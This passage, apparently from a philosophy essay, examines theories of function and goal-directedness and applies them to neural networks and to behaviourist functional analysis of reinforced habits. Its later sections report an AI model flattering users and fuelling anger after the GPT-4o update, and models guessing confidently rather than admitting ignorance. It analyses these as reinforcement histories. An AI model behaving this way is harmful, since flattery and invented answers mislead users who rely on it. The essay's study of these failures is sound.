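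Garson answers that the items must belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The rocks don't belong to such a population, so they have no functions. This condition doesn't settle how many rounds of selection are needed, or how strong the selection must be. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, and the rival theories have it too. Dong and Piccinini say that it may be fine to leave "regular enough" vague, and Cummins allows that talk of functions can be more or less appropriate.

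### Two questions

Perhaps the theories conflict less than they seem to. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan treats her notion of function and Cummins's as tools that are both useful in biology. Mitchell agrees that scientists use "function" in different projects, and Dong and Piccinini accept that it sometimes means an effect that selection favoured. We can use a history of selection to explain why animals have hearts, and the heart's causal role to explain how blood gets around the body. Even the causal role can vary with the question. In an example from *A Modal Theory of Function*, the eyelid's function is to keep the eye moist if we are analysing how the eye stays moist.

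This pluralism is persuasive, but it doesn't resolve every disagreement. Hundertmark objects that, besides pointing out that all these properties exist, pluralists have to say where each notion applies and which one we are using when we call a kidney defective.

### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose engineers train a network to pick out photographs of dogs, and one of its units responds to floppy ears. Separately, a program fills a network of the same design with random weights, which happen to match the trained network's exactly. Even with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, and every pattern equally likely, the chance of a match is less than one in 10^4,816. But if it happened, the two networks would give the same output for every photograph.

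On Cummins's theory, the unit has the same function in both networks, because detecting floppy ears helps explain how each one recognises dogs. Bigelow and Pargetter suggest extending their theory to artefacts by asking whether people would select a thing for its effects. Anyone who needed to sort photographs would have the same reason to choose either network, so the theory applies equally to both. Dong and Piccinini say that an artefact created by accident has a function if it regularly serves its users' goals, so the chance network's unit acquires a function once people rely on it. On the organisational theory, neither unit has a function, at least if we consider the networks alone, because detecting ears does nothing to keep a network in existence.

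Only the historical theories distinguish the two. On the selected-effects theory, the trained unit can have the function of detecting floppy ears if training is the right kind of selection, but the unit in the chance network has no function. McClamrock's condition also distinguishes them if detecting ears helped to shape the trained unit. An investigator couldn't discover this difference by inspecting the weights or testing the networks on photographs, and would need a record of where the weights came from.

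A unit in later copies of the chance network could still have a function. Suppose a company kept copying the network because its floppy-ear unit made it better at finding dogs, and abandoned rival networks that did worse. The unit in the later copies would then have a history of selection, even though every weight was still the number the random program produced.

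## Which kinds of end-directed process should be told apart?

A unit that detects floppy ears doesn't travel towards anything, and neither does a heart. Other things do seem to head for an end. A swallow flies south, an acorn grows into an oak, a stone falls to the ground, and the loss falls as engineers train a network. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems. In a passage that Hennig quotes, he explained that biologists could then describe something as end-directed without treating Aristotle's teleology as a force that makes things happen. (Hennig adds that the adjective had appeared in a very similar sense some twenty years earlier.)

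Pittendrigh didn't define "teleonomic" carefully, and biologists later used it for both activities and useful structures. Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, restricted it to activities guided by a program, and coined "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end through physical law alone. In *What Makes Biology Unique*, Mayr (2004) listed five things that people had called teleological and argued that each needs a different explanation.

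### Mayr's five classes

**Teleomatic processes** have endpoints but no goals. Examples are a hot iron bar cooling to room temperature, a river flowing into the sea, and a lump of uranium decaying. It makes no sense to ask what these processes are for, just as it makes no sense to ask for what purpose lightning struck a particular tree. Mayr thinks Aristotle already distinguished such processes from the growth and behaviour of living things, although Aristotle is commonly read as giving falling rocks a purpose.

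**Teleonomic processes.** A beaver builds a dam and a fertilised egg grows into an adult because of a program, which Mayr defines as "coded or prearranged information that controls a process" and leads it toward a goal. The program is material and exists before the process starts, so it solves the problem of timing much as a desire does in Hempel and Oppenheim's account of human action. A closed program has all its instructions in the genes, while an open one is filled in by experience. For example, a gosling's genes make it follow a parent, but it learns which animal to follow.

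**Adapted features.** Hearts, wings and the valves in veins evolved by natural selection. Mayr thinks it misleading to call them teleological, partly because they are structures, not movements towards anything. Okasha (2022) writes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Mayr also argues that nothing was seeking these features while they evolved. When a biologist writes that species evolved barriers to interbreeding in order to protect their genes, Mayr takes this to mean only that individuals that avoided interbreeding left more offspring.

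This is mostly an objection to a word. Mayr still thinks "Why do veins have valves?" is a good question, and credits it with leading Harvey to discover the circulation of the blood. An adapted feature still has a consequence etiology, so we can explain it by what it does.

**Purposive behaviour.** Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" because he didn't want to tie biology to human psychology. Research on animals later changed his mind. Jays bury acorns in autumn and come back for them when other food runs out. A pride of lionesses may split in two, one group moving behind the prey to cut off its escape. Mayr came to think that such planning is in principle the same in animals and humans.

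**Cosmic teleology** is the supposed tendency of nature as a whole towards perfection, which Mayr held doesn't exist. Closer study of the fossils showed no perfect series of species following straight evolutionary paths. Many biologists had believed that an inner drive pushed species along such paths. Mayr also denied that natural selection has a goal. He called it an optimization process, but said it often leads to fatal dead ends and keeps changing what it favours.

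### What counts as a program?

Mayr changed his mind about machines too. An essay of his, excerpted in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), describes an individual's genetically programmed action as no more and no less purposive than a programmed computer's. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006) reports that he still grouped organisms and machines together in 1974. He even included a loaded die, whose "program" is the weight placed inside it. Later he decided that artefacts are only analogous to teleonomic systems, which need a genetic program.

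Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, finds this paradoxical, since Mayr took the idea of a program from computers. The criticism seems right, because Mayr says in the same 2004 chapter that a program's origin is "quite irrelevant for its definition". If so, it is hard to see why a program that someone wrote should be only an analogue of one that evolved.

The loaded die also makes it hard to say what a program is. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that if a predictable ending is enough to make a process programmed, then a stone is programmed to fall. Mayr replied that a falling stone might kill someone in the mountains, and nobody would say it was programmed to do that. This doesn't answer Engels, whose objection concerns only the falling. Mayr's better reply is that all samples of a substance behave alike, while programs are specific and often unique. But a loaded die also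 lands as it does because of gravity and the position of a lump of metal. It differs from the stone mainly because someone put the metal there to make it land that way, so the die has a design etiology.

Whether a reflex counts as goal-directed also depends on its history. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought Mayr's view too broad because it would make the knee jerk goal-directed. Mayr accepted some reflexes as goal-directed, such as the blink that protects an eye from an approaching object, but he thought the knee jerk was probably an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound of the heart. Both reflexes depend on nervous wiring that exists in advance, but on Mayr's own account they differ in whether that wiring is an adaptation.

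Okasha's more basic worry is that the genome isn't much like a program. Which genes are active often depends on the surroundings, so a genome is not a fixed list of instructions that starts a process and steers it to its end. He concludes that Mayr's program is "at best a metaphor".

### Feedback and persistence

A criterion that doesn't mention programs came out of research during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour teleological only if it is controlled by the remaining distance to the goal. This criterion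 includes a target-seeking torpedo but excludes a clock, whose movement tends towards no final condition. Mayr's 1974 definition included clocks.

The feedback criterion leaves out some behaviour that looks plainly goal-directed. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful but not teleological. This example supports Mayr's view that feedback only makes a process more likely to reach its goal accurately, and that the essential thing is whatever starts the process.

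The criterion may also let in too much. If *g* is the gap between the temperature of a cup of tea and that of the room, then over each short interval

new *g* = old *g* − *c* × old *g*,

where *c* is a small positive number. The correction is proportional to the remaining gap, as it might be in a steering mechanism. Gradient descent can follow the same equation. Suppose a network has only one weight, *w*, and its loss is (*a*/2)(*w* − *w**)², where *a* is positive and *w** is the best setting. The slope is *a*(*w* − *w**), so if *g* is now the gap between *w* and *w**, each training step gives

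new *g* = old *g* − η*a* × old *g*.

With η*a* = 0.1, the gap shrinks by a tenth at every step, but with η*a* = 2.5, a gap of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, so the weight swings further and further from its best setting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light with badly damped feedback, and in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to their mouths.

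We therefore can't use the equation to tell which of these processes is goal-directed, so we have to look at what produces the correction. If we disconnected the part of the torpedo that detects the target, the torpedo would keep moving but stop homing. A training program has a similar component, the step that computes the slope, but the tea has none.

Nagel looked for the mark of goal-direction in behaviour instead. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain his two conditions with a bacterium that swims towards food. The bacterium is persistent because it gets back on course after a disturbance, whereas a thrown ball deflected by the wind does not. It is also plastic because it can reach the food from anywhere in the region where the concentration of food rises. But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any starting point, and returns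 there if we nudge it. Nagel added a further condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha finds that condition obscure.

Okasha doubts that any test based on behaviour alone can tell whether a process is goal-directed. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, so the goal can't be whatever the process reaches. The same movements also fit many possible goals. People often give up or change their minds, yet almost everyone counts human action as goal-directed.

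McShea and Babcock propose that persistence and plasticity are made possible by a large field that surrounds the moving thing and guides it wherever it strays. A ship's sound guides a torpedo, and the Milky Way helps a dung beetle roll its ball in a straight line. The proposal is useful because it shows that not all the information comes from inside the moving thing. However, gravity surrounds the marble too, so the proposal seems either to make the marble goal-directed or to need a further condition on how the moving thing uses the field.

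### Fact, bias or useful heuristic?

Mayr and Nagel both assumed that they knew which processes were goal-directed and only had to say what those processes had in common. Okasha asks whether they have anything in common. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. People also tend to see purposes where there are none, so we may group these processes together only because they remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

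He thinks the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to replace Mayr's program with an inner representation of the goal. A system might store a target state, compare it with the actual state and act to reduce the difference. The representation needn't be conscious. This account explains why human action belongs in the class, but it is much less clear that anything in a tadpole represents a frog.

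Okasha thinks that talk of animals' goals is sometimes literally true and sometimes a mistake. Scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and some researchers argue that only beliefs and desires can explain this. *Portia* spiders detour around obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way, which looks like planning, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson suggested a test for such cases. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit and not directed at the food.

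Biologists also speak of goals when explaining how a behaviour evolved. They may say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Bees don't literally want this, but Okasha thinks talking this way helps explain the behaviour. It works because an animal's traits have mostly evolved to serve one overall end, its reproductive success, and it fails when they haven't. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y. This benefits the X chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm, so asking what the fly is trying to achieve is misleading. The same caution applies to a chatbot if its training rewarded conflicting things, such as agreeing with users and correcting their mistakes.

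### How far ahead a system looks

Mayr's classes can also be divided by prediction, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had already used to rank behaviour. An amoeba follows a source directly, a cat runs to where the mouse will be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

Recent work has tried to refine Mayr's scheme along these lines, using the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to this theory, we can describe any system that maintains itself as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to keep its observations unsurprising. What matters for the classification is whether the model includes the future results of the system's own possible actions. A cup of tea cools according to its temperature now. A person who adds cold milk is comparing what would happen if she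 did and if she didn't. On this theory, she acts so as to minimise

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain.

The harm might be a burnt tongue, and a careful sip might provide the information. Evolution is in the same category as the tea, because selection acts on existing variants and doesn't compare possible futures. This agrees with Mayr.

But the refinement divides his teleonomic class, because an egg growing into an adult, one of his best examples, may not model any alternatives. The theory can also describe a cooling cup as minimising free energy, so describing a system in these terms doesn't show that it looks ahead. The *Portia* spider did appear to look ahead. To show that a system does, we need separate evidence that its predictions of different outcomes affect what it does.

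### Four cases from AI

Some writers apply their distinctions to machines. Mayr counted programmed computers as teleonomic in 1974, Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the torpedo as teleological, and McShea and Babcock count self-driving cars as goal-directed because signals from cell towers guide them. The table's classifications of neural networks are extrapolated from Mayr's definitions and are not his own.

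In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that determines which action is taken in each situation. The last two cases concern a warehouse robot that goes to its charger.

| Case | Closest class | Purpose-talk this allows | Purpose-talk this does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss falls during training | Teleonomic, if a program that people wrote counts | The training program changes the weights in order to lower the loss | The network is trying to lower its loss |
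| Training shapes a unit that responds to floppy ears | Adapted feature, if training is enough like natural selection | The unit is there because detecting ears improved the output | The unit is looking for ears |
| A robot follows a fixed policy and turns left at a certain shelf | Teleonomic, if a learned program counts | It turns left in order to reach the charger, meaning that training kept the turn because it led there | It wants to reach the charger, or expects the turn to lead there |
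| A robot finds its way blocked, compares other routes and picks one | Purposive behaviour, if it represents the charger as its destination and its predictions guide the choice | It took the other aisle in order to reach the charger, which was its goal | It is conscious of the goal, or would pursue it in other situations |

The fall in the loss isn't teleomatic, because physical law alone doesn't produce it, although it looks teleomatic, especially if we picture a walker going downhill. The loss falls because engineers wrote the program to step against the gradient, and the same computer could run a program that raised it. Training differs from evolution in that people chose what it should optimise. But the loss can fall without anything in the network representing it.

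A policy is fixed when its weights no longer change, but the robot may still use feedback all the way to the charger, for example by steering round a box that its camera shows. That makes it hard to distinguish from a robot that plans. Either might take another aisle when the first is blocked, if training had included enough blocked aisles. As with the spider, the two differ in what produces the detour.

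### When the program was learned

A trained network partly fits Mayr's idea of an open program. The gosling's genes give it the tendency to follow a parent, and experience determines whom it treats as the parent. Engineers choose the form of a network's calculation and the training procedure, while training sets nearly all the detail that determines its behaviour. The network might qualify as teleonomic if a program's origin is irrelevant, but not if the program must be genetic.

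It is still unclear whether the weights are a program in Mayr's sense. They exist before the network acts and control what it does, but so do random weights. A program must also lead towards a goal, and Mayr says it contains a blueprint of that goal. For organisms, he can appeal to natural selection, which keeps adjusting the program according to the value of the endpoint it reaches. The corresponding claim for a network, that training adjusted the weights because of where they led, depends on whether training is a kind of selection.

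Mayr's distinction between adapted features and programs is also harder to draw inside a network. A heart is distinct from the genes that guided its growth, but the weights that make a unit respond to floppy ears are both a lasting structure that training shaped and part of the instructions the computer follows for each new photograph. Mayr saw a similar overlap in animals when he suggested that adapted features might count as programs the body carries out.

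One network can also produce more than one class of behaviour without any change to its weights. A language model may apologise from habit, and later in the same conversation write out a plan, find that its code has failed and try another approach. The second activity is a better candidate for purposive behaviour, but only if the plan helps determine what the model does next. A model could instead write plans because its training text contained them, and then act independently of them.

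## What can a history of reinforcement tell us about what a behaviour is for?

A chatbot that apologises from habit is in some ways like Wright's dog, which begs because begging has brought it scraps. Behaviourist psychologists have studied such habits since the 1930s and have a method for finding which consequence keeps a habit going. The method doesn't require knowing what the animal or person wants, so it is natural to try it on a chatbot, whose wants (if it has any) are hard to establish.

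### Selection within a lifetime

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. If a hungry rat gets food when it presses a lever, it will press the lever more often. In *Selection by Consequences*, the behaviourist Skinner (1981) argued, as he had as early as 1953, that reinforcement does within a lifetime what natural selection does across generations. An animal's new behaviours become common or die out because of their consequences, much as new traits do.

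We would normally say that a rat presses a lever in order to get food. Skinner said instead that the rat presses because food followed its earlier presses. A future goal cannot cause present behaviour, and Hempel and Oppenheim had solved this problem by replacing the goal with a present desire and belief. Skinner replaced it with past consequences, for people as well as rats. On his view, "in order to" is shorthand for a reinforcement history, the record of which rewards or punishments followed which behaviours in which situations.

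Skinner thought the two kinds of selection were connected. The ability to learn from consequences evolved, and a species that quickly learns what its surroundings require needs less inborn behaviour. He also believed that cultures evolve through the effects of their practices on the whole group, and these effects may differ from the rewards to each member. He held that selection by consequences occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make.

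The comparison isn't exact. A lever press is over in a second, so what lasts is the rat's tendency to press, which reinforcement strengthens without copying. In practice, hardly anyone has a record of what followed each of a child's actions since birth, so behaviour analysts, who apply Skinner's approach to practical problems, change the consequences now and watch what happens to the behaviour.

### Four conditions

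They call this method functional analysis. Cummins used the same name for a different method, which explains what a system can do by what its parts can do. A review from SWPS University in Warsaw, *Functional analysis: what have we learned in 85 years?* (2023), describes some of the early experiments. In 1965 the psychologist Ivar Lovaas and colleagues studied a nine-year-old girl who hurt herself more when adults responded with sympathy, and less when they stopped. In 1976 Carr and colleagues described a boy who hurt himself when adults gave him instructions. He did so less when an adult said "Okay, let's go", which usually meant the instructions were over, but carried on when the adult said "The sky is blue".

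Each of these studies tested one possible consequence. Brian Iwata and colleagues combined several tests in a study published in 1982 and reprinted in 1994. The participants were nine children and adolescents with developmental disabilities who injured themselves, for example by banging their heads, slapping their faces or biting themselves. Each went through four conditions repeatedly, in 15-minute sessions over several days.

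| Condition | The situation | What follows self-injury | What a raised rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | There are toys, and an adult who is busy with work | The adult comments on the behaviour and briefly touches the child | Attention maintains the behaviour |
| Demand | An adult gives the child difficult schoolwork | The adult stops the work and turns away for 30 seconds | Escape from work maintains it |
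| Alone | The child is in an empty room without toys | Nobody responds | The act produces its own reward, such as a sensation |
| Play | There are toys and no work, and the adult gives praise and touch every 30 seconds if the child isn't self-injuring | The adult ignores it | Nothing by itself, because this is the control |

The first three conditions change the situation as well as the consequence. An ignored child has more reason to seek attention, just as a hungry rat has more reason to seek food. The play condition removes these reasons by giving attention and toys freely and making no demands.

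Most participants hurt themselves at consistently higher rates in one condition, but the condition differed from person to person. Self-injury seemed to be maintained by attention in some participants, by escape in others, and by the sensation itself in the rest. The frequency and severity of the behaviour were not much of a guide to its function. Its form was not much of a guide either, since a person who hurt themselves in several ways did all of them most often in the same condition. Structure-function fit would be little help here, because head-banging does not look suited to escaping schoolwork.

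### The same act, two treatments

Suppose two children bang their heads during lessons, and their teacher decides to ignore it. One child does it because adults rush over. Ignoring him removes the consequence that maintains the behaviour, so he should gradually stop, which behaviourists call extinction. The other child does it because the lesson stops. When the teacher turns away, the lesson stops again, which reinforces the head-banging. Iwata (2016), in *Functional Analysis of Problem Behavior*, uses this contrast to argue that we can't predict what a procedure such as planned ignoring will do until we know the function of the behaviour.

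The second child's teacher should instead continue the lesson through the head-banging, if that is safe, and teach the child another way to get a break. The first child needs to learn another way to get attention. Iwata describes a three-year-old called Henry, who banged his head and had no useful speech. Therapists first gave him constant attention and ignored the head-banging. They then taught him to get attention by waving, and gradually made him wait longer for it, up to four minutes.

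There is experimental evidence that treatments work better when they match a behaviour's function. In *What makes extinction work*, Iwata and colleagues (1994) studied three children with developmental disabilities who banged their heads. A functional analysis suggested attention as the cause for one child, escape for another and sensation for the third. The researchers then tried different kinds of extinction, each withholding one of these consequences. The head-banging fell only when the treatment withheld the consequence that the analysis had identified. The sample was small, but the researchers introduced and withdrew treatments for each child, so they could compare the same child's behaviour under different conditions.

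This result is more convincing than a raised rate in a test session, which shows only that a consequence *can* maintain the behaviour. The test may even give the behaviour a new function. Some analysts add a condition in which the child gets a favourite object after each self-injury. According to the Warsaw review, Beavers and colleagues warned in 2013 that this condition can produce false positives if no one has first reported that the child gets objects this way at home. The duration of the reward can also affect the results. In a 1996 study, Fisher and colleagues found that behaviour was most frequent in whichever condition had the longest-lasting reward, and that rates became similar when the rewards lasted equally long.

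### What the reviews report

In *Functional analysis of problem behavior*, Melanson and Fahmie (2023) reviewed 326 studies from the previous decade, which reported 1,333 outcomes. The behaviour differed clearly between conditions in 91.1% of the outcomes. A single function, most often escape, explained the behaviour in 61% of cases, and the other 39% involved more than one. The share involving more than one function had been about 14% in a 2003 review and 24% in the review by Beavers and colleagues.

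The rise may come partly from changes in the method. Researchers now often put several kinds of problem behaviour into one analysis, so aggression that gets attention and self-injury that ends a lesson can look like one behaviour with two functions. The psychologist Gregory Hanley has also popularised a quicker version, in which the test condition combines all the consequences that carers suspect. A 2020 review of 17 studies found that treatments based on this version typically reduced problem behaviour by at least 90%. But if attention and escape always arrive together, we can't tell whether either alone would have maintained the behaviour.

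These reviews probably overstate how often the method gives a clear answer, since researchers may be less inclined to publish an analysis that found nothing. Iwata cites one study of a shortened version, in which analysts identified a function in only 40 of 79 cases. Nearly 90% of the studies from the last decade included children, and around three quarters included autistic people, so we know much less about how well the method works for adults who aren't autistic.

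Watching people in their normal surroundings is a poor substitute for experiment. Contreras, Tate and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of the correspondence between descriptive assessment and functional analysis*, found that observation and experiment gave exactly the same answer in only 50% of comparisons. Observation was better at ruling out a function than at finding one. We would expect this if adults nearly always rush over to a child who is banging his head, because an observer will then see attention follow the behaviour whether or not attention maintains it.

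### Antecedents and consequences for a model

Behaviour analysts record what happened before a behaviour (the antecedent), the behaviour itself, and what followed it (the consequence). For a language model, the antecedent is the input it receives, including the user's message and the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The behaviour is a type of output, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, rather than a particular string of words.

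The closest counterpart of a reinforcing consequence is the reward that the training program assigns to an output and then uses to change the model's weights. A user's thanks don't change the weights unless the developer uses them in training.

To test whether a reward produced a habit, developers could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, with the suspected reward in only one of them. Like comparing the attention condition with the play condition, this would show that the reward can produce the habit, but not that it did so in the original model. The second conclusion would be reasonable only if the developers used the original training data and rewards. They could also keep the weights fixed and change the prompt, which is like telling Carr's boy that the lesson is over. This would show which situations bring out the habit, but not which reward produced it.

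Extinction doesn't carry over so neatly. Suppose that a model adds a compliment to its answers with probability *p*, that answers with a compliment get an average reward of *r*₁, and that answers without one get *r*₀. The average reward is then *p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₀. In the simplest case, training adjusts a single number *z*, where *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Working out the slope of the average reward gives

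average change in *z* = η × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where η is again the size of the step. If compliments earn 1 point more than their absence, *p* is 0.5 and η is 1, one step raises *p* to about 0.56. If *p* starts at 0.01, the same step raises it only to about 0.0101, because training has few compliments to reward.

If the developers now stop rewarding compliments, *r*₁ equals *r*₀ and the average change is zero. The model goes on paying compliments as often as before. A rat whose lever stops delivering food will eventually stop pressing it, but a model needs a reason to change. Developers therefore have to reward answers without compliments more highly, or return to weights from before the habit developed. (In a real network, training on something else may also weaken the habit by accident.)

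### The over-agreeable update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Developers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

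This gives "the model flatters people in order to please them" a plausible history. Flattering answers pleased users, who gave them a thumbs-up, and training made such answers more probable. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and offered only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. Its remedies don't separate these causes either. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which altered the antecedent, and then restored the previous version of the model, which undid the whole update at once. As with Hanley's combined test, we can't tell which consequence mattered just because the remedy works.

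OpenAI usually tests many adjustments separately before combining them, which is close to a good functional analysis. It could have learned more from this procedure if it had also had a pre-launch test for sycophancy, which would have let it see how each adjustment affected that behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, OpenAI promised changes to training, which address the behaviour's consequences, and to system prompts, which address its antecedents.

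### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which developers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guessing persists because of how developers score models.

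Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average, so it scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *q* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit.

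They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The average score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 on average by guessing under the usual rule, but −3 under this one, so it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

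This is a good argument that the usual scoring favours guessing, but it does not show that the scoring produced the guessing. Training two copies of a model, one under each of the two scoring rules, would test that more directly. A test score can also influence a model without serving as a reward in training, because developers tend to keep the training methods that produce high-scoring models. In that case, the consequence, a high score, reinforces what the developers do, and the model's guessing persists as a result.

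### Goblins

A third case has better evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Investigators later found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

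That is evidence about the antecedent, and the system prompt could explain it, since the prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and goblins are playful. The investigators therefore also looked at the consequences. They compared outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins and some of which didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

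OpenAI also counted mentions of creatures during training in outputs without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward didn't apply. Mentions rose there too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from outputs with the prompt to outputs without it. Developers then used some of the model's outputs as examples for further training, which can spread a habit to later models. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with some raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

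Unlike the account of sycophancy, this one includes a measurement of what the suspected reward favoured. The measurement doesn't show that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways. The investigators could check this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again. OpenAI removed the reward from later training, but it also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if goblins became less common, we couldn't tell how much each change had contributed.

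### Once the weights are fixed

A functional analysis of a child's behaviour finds the consequences that maintain it now. If a child bangs their head for attention and adults stop responding, the child's behaviour changes. A deployed model usually has fixed weights (η = 0 in the equation above), so users' responses don't reinforce its behaviour. A model that flatters users would therefore keep doing so even if they all came to hate flattery.

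During a conversation, a model may become less flattering after a user scolds it, much as a person would. But the scolding works as an antecedent, because it has become part of the input for the next answer. If the user starts a new conversation, the flattery returns, unless a memory feature has saved the complaint and added it to the new input. An investigator who praised a chatbot's flattery in some sessions and ignored it in others could learn how the model responds to praise in its input, but not what had reinforced the flattery in training.

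We should usually explain a deployed model's behaviour in the past tense, then. Training may have made a model courteous because courtesy pleased people, but pleasing people today doesn't keep it courteous. Functional analysis can still help if investigators apply it to the training process, where they can change the reward and see how the behaviour changes.

The present consequences of a model's behaviour do affect whether people keep using it. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, then withdrew it within days once its behaviour became clear. If those users liked the flattery, pleasing people was part of the reason the model reached the public, regardless of how training had changed its weights. But they may have liked something else about it, and we couldn't tell from their overall ratings.

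### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

Not all of a model's habits come from rewards. In pre-training, a sentence's effect on its readers doesn't change the weights. If low loss counts as a reward, it is a reward for matching the next word. The people who wrote courteous letters may have learned to do so because courtesy got them what they wanted. A model that learns courtesy from those letters copies the writers' habit without sharing their history of reinforcement.

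Guessing can begin in the same way. Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training tends to produce false statements even when every statement in the training text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. A model that has learned the general form of statements about birthdays, but not a particular person's date, will spread its probability over many dates, at most one of which is right. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of such errors should be at least roughly the proportion of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

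The result assumes that the model's probabilities are about as accurate overall as pre-training normally makes them. A model could avoid all such errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would predict text very badly. So a model may begin to invent birthdays because it learned to imitate text, and continue because later scoring did not discourage it. The reinforcement history can then explain why the habit persists but not how it arose, just as selection for flight can explain why feathers were kept but not how they arose. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help to separate the habit's origin from the reason it persists.

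### What happens in a new situation?

Critics of behaviourism object that a history of reinforcement doesn't determine what someone will do in a new situation. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued along these lines in his 1959 review of Skinner's book on language. People constantly say and understand sentences that are new to them, so we can't predict what they will say next from a list of the sentences that earned them rewards. Cognitive psychologists conclude that we also need to know what the person has learned, such as a rule or a belief about what leads to what.

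The same problem arises for models. Suppose that training rewards a model for agreeing with users, but all the users in training happen to be right. The model might learn to agree with people or to say what is true. We can't tell from this history how it will answer the first user who is wrong. The goblins are a real example. We could learn from a record of the rewards that creature words scored well under the Nerdy prompt, but not whether they would turn up elsewhere.

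A behaviourist can reply that nobody expected a list of rewards to be enough. Animals generalise, so a pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light will also peck at a slightly bluer one, and experimenters can measure how quickly the pecking falls off as the colour changes. OpenAI made a similar measurement when it counted mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt. The behaviourist can add that "it has learned a rule" explains very little if our only evidence for the rule is the behaviour we wanted to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim made the same objection to motives that people invent after the event.

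I think the reply works as advice about method, but it concedes the main point.

The experimenters have to measure how the pigeon generalises because they can't deduce it from the record of its rewards. Two networks with identical rewards can also generalise differently if they started from different random weights. After training, a network's next answer depends on its weights and its input (plus any random draw), so the history matters only through its effect on the weights. Explaining why a model mentions goblins requires the history, but finding out whether it will mention them to a lawyer asking about a contract requires testing the model or working out what it learned.

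## Is training a neural network a selection process that gives its parts functions?

According to the selected-effects theory, a unit that responds to floppy ears has the function of detecting them only if training is the right kind of selection. Millikan's version of the theory also requires copying. That seems to rule out training, because a program that adjusts a network's weights doesn't copy earlier weights the way young hawks inherit their parents' eyes. Anyone who thinks training gives functions to a network's parts therefore needs a historical theory that doesn't require copying.

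### Features that last because of feedback

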